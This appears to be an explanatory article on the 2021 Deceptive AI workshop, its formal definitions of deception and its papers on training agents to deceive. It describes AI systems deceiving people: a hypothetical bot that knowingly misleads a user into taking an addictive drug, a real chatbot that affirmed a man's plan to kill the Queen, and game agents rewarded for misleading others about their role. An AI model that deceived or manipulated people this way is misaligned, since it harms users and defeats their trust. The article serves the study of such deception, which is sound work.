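# DeceptAI 2021: the Second International Workshop on Deceptive AI

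## What was DeceptAI 2021, and who organised it?

DeceptAI 2021, the Second International Workshop on Deceptive AI, was a one-day academic meeting about machines that deceive. It took place online on 19 August 2021 alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large general conference that was due to meet in Montreal that year. The organisers were Peta Masters of the University of Melbourne, Stefan Sarkadi of the French national computer science institute Inria, and Ben Wright of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The programme included six papers, two invited talks and four panel discussions. The workshop predated the language-model agents that now dominate discussion of AI deception, and most of its papers either described software designed to deceive or tried to define deception in formal logic.

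### The vocabulary

In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way round chair legs is a simple example. When several agents affect one another, as drivers do at a junction without traffic lights, researchers call them a multi-agent system.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. A family that leaves the hall light on while away deceives a burglar who concludes that someone is home. The family hasn't lied, because lying means saying something you believe to be false, and they said nothing. A lie can also fail to deceive, as when a child with chocolate around her mouth falsely denies touching the cake and her father doesn't believe her.

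Authors differ on what else deception requires. Suppose a colleague says that the 5.15 train is running because she mistakenly believes it is. She has caused a false belief, but few people would say that she deceived anyone. One definition therefore requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, and a stricter one also requires the deceiver to disbelieve it. Both are hard to apply to machines, because there is no agreement on what it would take for a program to intend or disbelieve anything. *AI Deception*, a later survey by Park and colleagues, avoids this problem by defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI deception*, an overview of the problem in language models, retains a strategic element to distinguish deception from output that misleads by accident. It leaves open whether apparent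 deception by these models is genuine.

A deceiver usually does better with some theory of mind, meaning a model of what others believe and want. A mother who hides a birthday present in the laundry room because her son never looks there is using one. If her son finds it and acts surprised on his birthday because he knows she thinks he hasn't found it, he is using a second-order theory of mind, a model of what she believes about his beliefs. Epistemic logic is a formal language for statements about knowledge, including knowledge of what others know. If *p* stands for "the shop is shut", K for "knows that" and ¬ for "not", then "Ann knows that Bob does not know that the shop is shut" is written K<sub>Ann</sub> ¬K<sub>Bob</sub> *p*.

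Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. In a hidden-role game, players do not know who is on which side. In the party game Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves and try to avoid being voted out. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) applies reinforcement learning to such games and adds a training bonus called Bayesian belief manipulation. The agent receives this bonus for actions that it predicts will lower other players' belief in its true role, whether or not it goes on to win.

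### From a prediction to a workshop

By 2021, the idea that machines would deceive on purpose was two decades old. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist in Rome who sat on one of the workshop's panels, set it out in *Artificial liars* (2000). He argued that the motives would include war, commerce and fraud, but also goodwill towards the user. *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, an extended abstract of the same argument, gives examples. A database that holds secrets may have to give an unauthorised user a deliberately wrong answer, with a cover story, because a refusal can itself reveal that there is something to hide. A shopping agent should not start by revealing the most its owner would pay. A personal assistant might be less than truthful for its user's own good, as when a doctor plays down a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient.

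The database case best supports the word "necessarily", since the false answer is the security measure. Bargaining supports it less well. A low bid deceives only a seller who takes it for the buyer's true valuation, and some ways of selling remove the motive to deceive. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders who know what the item is worth to them do best to bid that amount. Castelfranchi recognised this possibility and listed the design of mechanisms that reduce the incentive to lie among the problems to work on. The doctor's case depends on whether keeping quiet counts as deceiving, which is a matter of definition. The argument does establish that honest owners will sometimes want deceptive agents, even if machines never develop motives of their own.

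Researchers still had not agreed on what deception is. Sarkadi (2020) opened *Call for Papers 1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI at ECAI20* with "There is no dominant theory of deception", and added that existing work treats the components of deception separately and sometimes contradicts itself about them. The call, issued in January 2020, invited people to a workshop in Santiago de Compostela that June, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). In March, Sarkadi (2020) moved the meeting to late August in *CfP DeceptECAI2020*. Because of the pandemic, it took place online, on 30 August 2020, under the name DeceptECAI.

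*Organisers* (International Workshop on Deceptive AI, 2020) lists four organisers for that first meeting: Sarkadi, then finishing a doctorate at King's College London; his King's colleague Peter McBurney; Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne; and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and MIT. Sarkadi's thesis is titled *Deception*, and the computer science bibliography dblp dates it to 2021.

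They worried about more than Castelfranchi did. DeceptECAI's *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI @ECAI2020* (2020), the event's web page, distinguished deceptive tools from deceptive agents. Deepfakes, troll bots and the language model GPT-3 were tools used by people who reason and act deceptively. An agent might one day have its own reasons to deceive, and the page described a scenario in which machines talk humans into voting for some entity as a step towards an ulterior goal. It traced the idea to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a man answers an interrogator's questions so as to pass for a woman, for instance by describing his hair as shingled. The page gave no evidence for the voting scenario beyond its plausibility, but the scenario did shape the day's one panel, on how to hold deceptive machines accountable. McBurney (2020) circulated the panel's announcement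 in *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI*. The invited speaker was the logician Hans van Ditmarsch, on lies, deception and computation.

The 2020 papers were more practical. Peta Masters and colleagues at Melbourne surveyed deception across AI research and sorted it into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. Wally Smith, also at Melbourne, and colleagues drew on stage magic. A conjuror's success depends on props, sightlines and the order of events as well as on cunning, and they argued that research on deceptive agents should likewise study the environment in which the deceiver acts. They were designing a game called MindTrails to try this out, in which a software agent plays against a human. Its rules were meant to be simple enough to state exactly but still allow many kinds of trick. The paper described work in progress and did not test the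 method.

In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan ran a simulated test inspired by a crowd outside a stadium. A man notices a woman hurrying away but thinks little of it until a second person hurries after her. He then follows, and so do others. The second person may have been the woman's accomplice, or shill. In the simulation, a leader robot tries to draw a group of "mark" robots to a spot 200 metres away. Each mark wanders slowly until the number of fast-moving robots it can see reaches its own threshold, then flocks towards them. Shills look exactly like marks, but they set off when the leader signals and are attracted both to the leader and to any other fast-moving robot.

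When every mark had a threshold of one or two, shills made no significant difference, because the leader alone usually pulled most of the group along. Shills mattered more in a group of twelve marks with thresholds from one to seven. In theory, a lone leader could still start a chain reaction, with the first follower triggering the next, but in the simulation the chain usually broke. Over ten runs in open ground, the median share of marks delivered to the goal was zero with no shills, 42 per cent with one and 100 per cent with two. Two shills and a leader make three fast robots at the start, enough to set off five of the twelve marks at once if they are all in view.

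The trick was fragile. If the shills were too strongly attracted to the flock, its pull cancelled the leader's and the robots stalled. If a large obstacle blocked the way, the shills lost sight of the leader, the only robot that knew where the goal was, and the median fell back to zero. Each condition was also run only ten times. The marks follow a rule for counting fast neighbours and hold no beliefs in any rich sense, so this is deception on a loose behavioural definition but perhaps not on a strict one. Pettinati and Arkin's laboratory wanted the result partly for defence, because a team that knows how shills work can look for countermeasures.

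### The 2021 meeting

Sarkadi, now at Inria, was the only one of the four 2020 organisers to stay on, and Masters and Wright joined him. In its call for papers, DeceptAI (2021) repeated the sentence about the missing theory and grouped its questions under five themes. The behaviour theme covered what machine behaviour should count as deceptive and how studying it differs from studying deception in humans. The reasoning and cognition themes covered the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour, including which kinds of reasoning are more prone to it. The fourth theme covered the effects on society and how to limit the harm. The fifth, engineering principles, covered how to build agents so that their makers can tell when and why the agents deceive, and whether anyone should build deceptive machines at all. Authors could submit full papers of 16 pages, short papers of eight, or position papers of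 two to six, and at least two members of the programme committee would review each one.

The final programme and the proceedings both give the workshop's date as 19 August, but some pages give different dates. In the April mailing *CfP*, Sarkadi (2021) announced it for 21–23 August, marked "TBD" (to be decided). The EasyChair submission page (DeceptAI, 2021) kept those dates without the note.

The organisers split the day into two four-hour sessions to suit people on three continents. The first began at 8 a.m. in London, which was 5 p.m. in Melbourne and 3 a.m. in Montreal, the nominal host city. The second began at 2 p.m. in London and 9 a.m. in New York. The Deceptive AI workshop series had promised a "heavily discussion-based" event, and the timetable matched that description, with four of the eight hours for panels, two for papers and two for invited talks.

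| Panel | Question, in paraphrase | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What stands in the way of effective deceptive AI? | Cristiano Castelfranchi, Carlo Kopp, Chiaki Sakama, Liz Sonenberg |
| 2 | Can there be a best practice for designing and deploying deceptive agents? | Martin Caminada, Timotheus Kampik, Sarah Keren, Marija Slavkovik |
| 3 | What problems of deception arise when AI systems deal with humans? | Micah Clark, Nishanth Sastry, Alan Wagner, Ben Wright |
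| 4 | What are models of deception for: representing it, predicting it, detecting it? | Ronald Arkin, Emiliano Lorini, Stefan Sarkadi, Sara Uckelman |

The first two questions presuppose that people will build deceptive agents deliberately, and are about how to do it well. This is closer to Castelfranchi's view than to the 2020 web page, which described machines pursuing their own ends. The panellists also came from a fairly small circle. Half of the sixteen had organised the first workshop or served on its programme committee.

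Carlo Kopp of Monash University, who gave the morning's invited talk, had worked on information warfare since the 1990s and was one of two researchers who independently found a basis for deception in information theory in 1999. Roughly, that approach treats the deceiver as someone who interferes with a communication channel, for example by burying the true signal in noise or sending a counterfeit. In his abstract, Kopp complained that scientific work on how deception works lags badly behind non-scientific empirical work, and blamed the number of fields the subject spans: information theory, decision theory, game theory and the study of cognitive cycles. The talk was to cover the main models from each field and the difficulty of applying them to practical problems in AI.

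Serena Villata, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, opened the second session with a talk on deceptive argumentation. Artificial argumentation is the branch of AI that constructs arguments, compares them and works out which ones are warranted. It is vulnerable to arguments intended to mislead. Villata discussed how machine learning and formal reasoning might identify such arguments in debates, and the ethical problem that work on detecting them may also help in generating them.

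Three of the six papers were full length: Aitchison and colleagues' paper on the hidden-role game, Chiaki Sakama's account of deception in a logic of belief and causation, and a logical theory of influence, persuasion and deception by Grégory Bonnet, Christopher Leturc, Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor. Among the short papers, *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) proposed a model of deceptive planning for military simulations. Masnoon Nafees, Shimei Pan, Zhiyuan Chen and James Foulds presented a neural network for modelling impersonation of social media users, and Hung-Chiao Chen discussed deceptive nudges towards better sleep, an idea close to Castelfranchi's well-meaning personal assistant.

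### The proceedings

The two workshops share one 179-page book, *Deceptive AI* (2021), which Springer published on 1 December of that year as volume 1296 of its series Communications in Computer and Information Science. Its editors were Sarkadi, Wright and Masters, who organised the 2021 workshop, and McBurney, who had helped to organise the 2020 workshop but not the second. Neither workshop had exactly this group as its organisers.

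Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues (2021) selected 12 of 16 submissions for *Deceptive AI*, but those figures combine both years, so they give no acceptance rate for 2021 alone. Three in four is a high acceptance rate, so inclusion shows that a paper passed review at a young specialist workshop but not that it beat heavy competition. The volume's four parts cover conceptual frameworks, agent-based approaches, logic-based approaches and machine learning approaches. It includes all three full papers from 2021: Aitchison and colleagues' (chapter 5), Sakama's (chapter 8) and Bonnet and colleagues' (chapter 9).

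## How did the workshop's papers define deception?

Two of the three full papers from 2021 gave formal definitions of deception, and both centred on the hearer's beliefs. A definition of deception has to include changes in those beliefs, but earlier logical work had mostly dealt with the speaker. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) defined lies, bullshit, withheld information and half-truths by what a speaker believes, intends and communicates. On their account, a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. Nobody has to believe it either, so they left out changes in the hearer's beliefs and remarked that a logic with time or action would suit those better.

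### Deception as cause and effect

Chiaki Sakama's workshop paper defines deception as a causal relation between what a speaker says, or fails to say, and a false belief in the hearer. Its logic contains causal rules meaning that if one thing holds, then there is a cause for another. Each belief has a time stamp, so B<sub>a</sub><sup>t</sup> φ means "*a* believes φ at time *t*", where φ stands for any statement.

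The causal link excludes cases in which a lie merely coincides with a false belief. Suppose a tourist believes a museum is open on Mondays because she read it in an old guidebook. A hotel clerk who knows it is closed that day tells her it is open, but she isn't listening. The clerk lied but did not deceive her, because the lie did not cause her false belief.

Sakama distinguishes four types of deception, according to whether the speaker says anything and whether they believe it. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviewed earlier definitions using the example of an estate agent who shows a customer round a flat, which can also illustrate all four of Sakama's types.

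| Type | What the estate agent says | What he believes | What the customer wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The flat was renovated recently | It was not | The flat was renovated recently |
| Bluffing | The previous tenants were happy | He never met them and has no idea | The previous tenants were happy |
| Truthful telling | The parquet shines brightly | It does, but it is cheap | The parquet is of high quality |
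| Omission | Nothing | The last tenant left because of noisy neighbours | The neighbours are quiet |

Bluffing differs from lying because the estate agent doesn't believe his claim is false. Sakama notes that the philosopher Thomas Carson disagrees and classes bluffing as a kind of lying. Lies of omission are not lies either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. Checking facts doesn't catch people who deceive by making only true statements.

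None of the four types requires an aim to mislead. Sakama defines intentional deception separately, and it differs from attempted deception because it has to succeed. The aim matters most in cases of omission. The postman might also know about the noisy neighbours and say nothing, when the customer would have known if he had spoken. It seems odd to say that he deceived her, and the obvious difference is that the estate agent kept quiet in order to let the flat.

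Indirect deception occurs when false information passes from person to person. If the customer repeats the story about the renovation to her brother, he ends up with a false belief that began with the estate agent's lie, although she did not think the story was false.

In self-deception the speaker and the hearer are the same person, as when a novelist who knows that her manuscript is bad tells herself that it is good until she believes it. Standard logics of belief, including the one that Sakama and colleagues used in 2014, have trouble representing this because they don't allow anyone to believe a statement and its negation at once. Adding time stamps to beliefs is one way to avoid the problem, since the novelist can then disbelieve her claim at one moment and believe it at the next. This works for someone who gradually persuades herself, but less well if self-deception involves a lasting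 inner conflict, a view that Sakama cites.

### Deception as a kind of persuasion

In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) wanted to connect deception to what the victim does next. Their logic describes a branching future, in which several courses of events are possible at any moment and the agents' choices help settle which one happens. Each course of events is good, bad or neutral for each agent.

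They start with persuasion, which they define like this:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = K<sub>i</sub><sup>post</sup> [i:dstit] X B<sub>j</sub> φ

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- B<sub>j</sub> φ means that agent *j* believes φ. More exactly, φ holds in every course of events that *j* finds plausible.
- X means "at the next step".
- [i:dstit] means that agent *i* deliberately sees to it that something happens. The choice that *i* makes guarantees the result whatever the others do, and the result was not inevitable anyway.
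- K<sub>i</sub><sup>post</sup> means that *i* knows this, given the choice *i* has made.

An agent *i* persuades an agent *j* of a proposition φ if *i* knows that its choice guarantees that *j* will believe φ at the next step, and this was not already inevitable. *i* may replace one of *j*'s old beliefs with a new one or keep *j* from dropping an existing belief.

Deception adds one condition:

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> X ¬φ

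Here ∧ means "and". In words, *i* persuades *j* of φ while believing that φ will be false at the next step. Bonnet and colleagues give the example of a student who tells a professor that family commitments kept him from studying, when he had none.

If the persuader instead doesn't know whether φ will be true or false, Bonnet and colleagues call it smooth-talking, as when a journalist spreads a rumour without knowing whether it is true. They equate this with what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit, but the definitions differ. Sakama and colleagues require that the speaker has no belief either way, while Bonnet and colleagues require only a lack of knowledge, and in their logic an agent can believe something without knowing it. A salesman who believes, but isn't certain, that his product is useless therefore counts as both a deceiver and a smooth-talker. Replacing knowledge with belief in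 the definition of smooth-talking would remove the overlap.

They then divide deception by what the deceiver expects it to do to the victim. It is malevolent if *i* believes that, if *j* believes φ, things will be bad for *j*:

MalevolentDeception(i, j, φ) = Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> X (B<sub>j</sub> φ → bad<sub>j</sub>)

The arrow means "if … then". The paper's example is a charlatan who sells a miracle cure for baldness. The formula for benevolent deception has "good" in place of "bad", and its example is an atheist philosopher who persuades people that good behaviour will take them to heaven. In reckless deception, *i* doesn't know whether the belief will be good or bad for *j*.

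In this kind of logic, the arrow makes "if A then B" true whenever B is true, even if A has nothing to do with B. Suppose a nurse tells a dying man a comforting lie and believes that things will go badly for him whatever he thinks. The condition for malevolent deception holds, because she believes the outcome will be bad. Bonnet and colleagues surely don't want that result. They need the condition to require that the false belief makes the outcome bad, which is a causal claim of the sort Sakama's logic is designed to express.

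Influence, finally, concerns what *j* does:

Influences(i, j, φ) = K<sub>i</sub><sup>post</sup> [i:dstit] X [j:rstit] φ

The new operator, [j:rstit], means that if *j* is rational, *j* sees to it that φ. So *i* knowingly brings it about that a rational *j* will make φ true. The operator has two versions, one for each way of being rational. An optimist picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, and a pessimist compares worst outcomes. Bonnet and colleagues prove that if *i* persuades *j* that one available action is good and no other is, and knows that *j* is an optimist who can take that action, then *i* influences *j* to take it.

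### The bot, the pills and the closet

They apply this to a story. John has back pain and looks for help online. A bot offers him a drug at a fair price. It describes the drug as an excellent remedy that he can take for any length of time without becoming dependent, although it knows the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops.

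The formal version leaves out the purchase and assumes John already has the drug. The bot knows that, once it recommends the drug, John will believe that taking it is the only way to end his pain and that it won't make him an addict. It also knows that John considers a future good only if he has neither pain nor addiction. The bot recommends the drug and knows that John will notice. It follows that John comes to see taking the drug as his only good option. The bot also knows that he is an optimist and that he could decline. John therefore takes the drug, and the bot has influenced him by persuasion.

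To show that this was also malevolent deception, Bonnet and colleagues add the premise that the bot knows the drug causes addiction and that addiction is bad for John. The case then meets every part of the definition, because the bot persuades John of the false statement that he will have taken the drug without becoming addicted, and believes both that this will be false and that the outcome will be bad for him.

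Ann removes the pills, which changes John's options but not his beliefs about the drug. He can then only do nothing, and choosing the only available option is rational by default for both optimists and pessimists. Ann knows this, so she too influences him. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation. The proof does not assume that Ann misleads John.

If Ann instead knows that John will open the closet and conclude that he has run out, she deceives him by persuading him of something she believes to be false. The deception is benevolent if she thinks it will do him good. The same act can be both regimentation and deception, depending on what the other person concludes from it.

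The proof also assumes the hardest part of persuasion. One of its premises is that John will believe whatever follows from the bot's recommendation, with no explanation of why he trusts an unknown bot with his health.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Suppose the bot is wrong and the drug is harmless. The bot has not deceived John by Sakama's definition, because he has no false belief, but it has by Bonnet and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the deceiver believes the statement to be false. Sakama's definition is closer to ordinary usage, since most people would say that the bot lied to John, or tried to deceive him, but that what he believed was true.

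Neither definition covers failed attempts, and Bonnet and colleagues say explicitly that theirs covers only successful deception. Their definition also requires the deceiver to know in advance that the deception will work, which few real swindlers do. An estate agent who lies about the parquet without knowing whether the customer is an expert does not deceive her under this definition, even if she believes the lie.

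Bonnet and colleagues also say that they don't explicitly model deception by telling the truth, which is one of Sakama's four types. They treat it as ordinary persuasion, possibly with bad motives. That is correct if φ is the sentence spoken, because the estate agent persuades the customer that the parquet shines, and it does. But their formula doesn't mention speech, so φ could also be the conclusion that the parquet is of high quality. If the estate agent knows that the customer will draw that conclusion, he already counts as a deceiver under the formula. Sakama's types would let them distinguish this case from a lie, which their formula doesn't do. A regulator would want that distinction, since a ban on false statements stops only some of the four types.

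The papers disagree less about intent than they first appear to. Bonnet and colleagues call persuasion deliberate, but their formula includes knowledge and choice, not a goal. By their definition, an unmarried woman deceives the man opposite her if she wears her grandmother's wedding ring out of fondness but is certain he will conclude that she is married, because she knowingly causes a belief she thinks is false. Sakama's basic definition is just as broad, but Sakama's separate category of intentional deception can distinguish her from someone who wears a ring to mislead.

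### What if the machine has no beliefs?

Both definitions refer to what the deceiver or speaker believes. This causes no problem for the bot in the story, because Bonnet and colleagues wrote its beliefs into the premises, and they describe words such as "persuader" and "mental state" as convenient shortcuts. Nobody can write in a language model's beliefs this way, and researchers disagree about whether it has any. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe one group, the inflationists, who hold that mental states play a key part in explaining what these models can do.

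Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, later extended the distinction between truth-telling, lying and bluffing to conversations that gradually shift someone's beliefs. Their example is a real exchange between a chatbot and a man who later received a nine-year sentence over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose. It replied that this was very wise and, when he asked why, that it knew he was very well trained. Brännström and colleagues classify the first reply as a lie and the second as a bluff. But these labels depend on the beliefs they assigned to the chatbot, which they treat as unobservable, and the same replies would count as sincere if they had assigned it different beliefs.

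One reply is to define belief by behaviour. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from Carson's definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It then defines belief and intention by what an agent would do. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. One can change part of the diagram and work out how the agents would respond. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been guaranteed. A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false,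 and S does not believe φ.

Their main example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T scores one point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one. S scores two points for not being attacked, and one point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one stable outcome, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S does better by defending, which earns two points, than by retreating, which would draw an attack and earn one.

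When S is weak, defending is deception. T holds back, as it would if it knew S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S defends to prevent the attack, since a weak S could have scored three by retreating if T were never going to attack. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

The definition also excludes honest failures. If a submarine correctly reports the position of a minefield, but the channel is so noisy that the other submarine misunderstands, the first submarine has not deceived it, because it did not intend to cause a false belief. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 per cent of the time and makes a wrong call in good faith is not deceiving anyone either, because the umpire believes the call is correct.

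Ward and colleagues' definition can be tested without deciding whether programs have minds. In principle, one could rerun John's bot with a harmless drug, or with a John who was going to buy anyway, and see whether its message changed. But "belief" in their sense sometimes differs from the ordinary kind. A strong S has seen that it is strong, yet by this definition it doesn't believe so, because the information makes no difference to what it does. That is harmless in the war game. But a salesman who sincerely thinks his dangerous pills are safe, and would say the same if he knew they weren't, deceives his customers by this definition, although he believes what he tells them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a graded one. The war game illustrates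 the second problem. Since S defends whether it is strong or weak, T learns nothing from the defence and should still put the chance of a strong S at 90 per cent, an estimate that is well founded even when S is weak.

Another reply is to define deception by its effect on the audience rather than by the deceiver's state of mind. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. He counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs on some question further from what she would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The bot's message to John is deceptive because a well-informed John would not think the drug safe. The estate agent's remark about the parquet is also deceptive, even though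 it is true, but an obvious lie that fools nobody is not.

This definition suits a regulator, who can judge a message without asking what produced it. The regulator must still judge what a well-informed person would conclude, which is easy for an addictive drug and much harder for a tax reform. The definition also doesn't distinguish deceiving from being wrong. If a chatbot had made up the claim that the drug was safe, as language models sometimes do, its message would be just as deceptive as the bot's. That may be the right result for protecting John, but not for deciding whether a system is working against its users, because an error and a strategy to mislead call for different remedies.

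*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) restores part of the requirement that deception be strategic. At minimum, a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals, where a "goal" is whatever makes useful sense of its behaviour. Systems that meet this condition then differ along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. The minimum condition excludes random mistakes but leaves some cases unclear. A model might first mislead a user by accident, get a good rating for it, and learn the habit through training. The false beliefs would then serve its apparent goal of earning good ratings, even though it may never have represented what the user believes.

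Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to behavioural definitions on these grounds, and adds that they don't tell researchers what to look for inside a model, which matters if a skilled deceiver behaves just like an honest system. Thormann would therefore bring back states like belief and intention in a generalised form. Researchers would still have to find these states in a model, and *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that nobody yet understands how a model's intentional states, if it has any, relate to the computations that researchers can observe. It also argues that even much more progress in reading those computations would probably not be enough for a reliable detector.

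## How did the workshop's papers make agents deceive?

Aitchison and colleagues tried to build a deceptive agent with reinforcement learning, by giving it extra reward for misleading the other players in a game. Earlier work had mostly modelled deception as a single choice, such as whether to send a false signal, but the team wanted a game in which misleading someone takes a long series of ordinary moves.

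### Rescue the General

The game Rescue the General puts six soldiers on a 32-by-32 grid: one red, one green and four blue. The blue soldiers know where the general is and win by dragging the general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. The red soldier wins by finding and shooting the general. The green soldier is a lumberjack who earns points by harvesting trees, whatever happens to the general.

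Blue and green soldiers can't see which team anyone else belongs to, so a blue soldier doesn't know which of the others will help. Red can see the team of every soldier in view. Players can't talk, only move and shoot, but each soldier has its own identifying colour, so the others can remember what it has done.

| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | 10 in total |
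| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue earns some of its ten points early, for reaching the general and moving the general towards the edge. Red scores five if time runs out, so it benefits when the blue soldiers are too wary to cooperate.

### Rewarding an agent for being misread

The extra reward, Bayesian belief manipulation, depends on how an action would change an observer's belief about the agent's role. Suppose a blue soldier watches the red one take action *a*. By Bayes' rule, the blue soldier should multiply its belief that the other is red by this factor:

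ρ = π<sub>red</sub>(a) / [P<sub>red</sub> π<sub>red</sub>(a) + P<sub>green</sub> π<sub>green</sub>(a) + P<sub>blue</sub> π<sub>blue</sub>(a)]

P<sub>red</sub> is the observer's current belief that the soldier is red, and π<sub>red</sub>(a) is the probability that a red soldier would take that action in that situation. The denominator is the overall probability of the action when the observer is unsure of the role. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action lowers the observer's belief that the soldier is red and negative if it raises it. The following numbers are invented.

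| | Red | Green | Blue | ρ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's belief beforehand | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | | |
| Probability of shooting at a soldier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.92 |
| Probability of walking to a tree | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.69 |

The overall probability of a shot is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2. So ρ is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the observer's belief that the soldier is red rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Walking to a tree also has an overall probability of 0.2, but a red soldier does it with probability 0.1, so the belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

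Under the formula, red gains little by fooling someone who already knows the truth. If the observer were 98 per cent sure that the soldier was red, and split the rest equally between green and blue, the walk to the tree would earn a bonus of only 0.03. Red can't profit by repeatedly exposing and hiding itself either, because with a perfectly Bayesian observer, the bonuses over a game add up to the log of the ratio of the starting belief to the final one, whatever happened in between.

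Red doesn't know what the observer believes, and the observer doesn't know what red has seen. A shot at the general looks suspicious to a blue soldier who knows that red can see the general, but it may look harmless to one who doesn't know the general is there. Red therefore needs a second-order theory of mind, a model of what others believe about it. Aitchison and colleagues trained part of each agent's neural network to predict what every other player thought the agent would do if it were red, green or blue. During training, they could compare the network's output with the other players' actual predictions.

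They discarded this part of the network after training. The finished red player's behaviour was therefore shaped by predictions of other players' beliefs, but it no longer has the component that made those predictions. It would be hard to show that such an agent meets Bonnet and colleagues' definition, which requires a deceiver to know what its victim will believe. The bonus rewards creating doubt as well as false belief. An observer who moves from 50 to 30 per cent confidence that a soldier is red may not have gained a false belief.

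### What the agents learned

Aitchison and colleagues did eight training runs of 50 million game steps each. In four runs, red received the bonus, which was weighted so that it made up about a quarter of red's reward, and in the other four nobody received it. Because an agent's opponents improve along with it during training, the researchers tested the agents from each run against opponents from all eight runs.

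By the end of training, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 if they had trained against deceptive opponents, and 0.707 ± 0.07 otherwise. A blue player who knew only its own role and the number of players on each team would score 0.659. The paper concludes that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if blue had seen nothing of the game.

The evidence for this is weak. The two 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.537 to 0.697 and 0.637 to 0.777, overlap, and both include 0.659. The difference could still be real, but four runs per group are too few to tell. The head-count figure is also hard to reproduce. A blue soldier's five companions are three blues, a green and a red, so going by head counts, each has a 0.6 chance of being blue, 0.2 of being green and 0.2 of being red. The paper uses geometric averages, and the obvious calculation with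 them gives about 0.45 over all six players, which is lower than even the deceived blue players scored.

Red's score improved more clearly, from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it, and those intervals don't overlap. But red still lost most of its games. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, the scores would mean red won about 6 per cent without the bonus and 14 per cent with it. The advantage appeared only at the end of training. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well.

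Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception is worth little to red in this game, or good deception is hard to find by trial and error. Red scored higher with the bonus, which suggests that red players without it missed a better strategy and so favours the second explanation. But the improvement was small, so the first may also be partly true.

The green player learned to disguise its role, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had started to pass itself off as green, so green had to stop looking green to avoid being shot by blue. This makes sense where red received the bonus, but it's less convincing where red didn't, since red hadn't learned to deceive there. If the explanation is right, rewarding one player for deception can lead another to deceive without being rewarded for it.

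### Planning backwards from the enemy's mistake

Lyndon Benke, who worked on Rescue the General, also took a different approach in the position paper on military simulations. Deception in these simulations usually serves some larger aim, just as the Trojan Horse was a way into the city. Benke and colleagues objected that most deception software tries to make an action as misleading as possible, as if misleading the enemy were the goal. The bonus in Rescue the General partly has this problem, because it rewards red for hiding its role even when that doesn't help it win.

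Their model builds on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the American military strategist John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. The agent works out most of its deception in the orient step, where it reasons backwards from its goal. Suppose a supply convoy must cross a northern bridge that an enemy patrol is guarding.

1. **Observe.** The planner gathers what it can see and what it knows from its briefing, including the patrol's position and habits.
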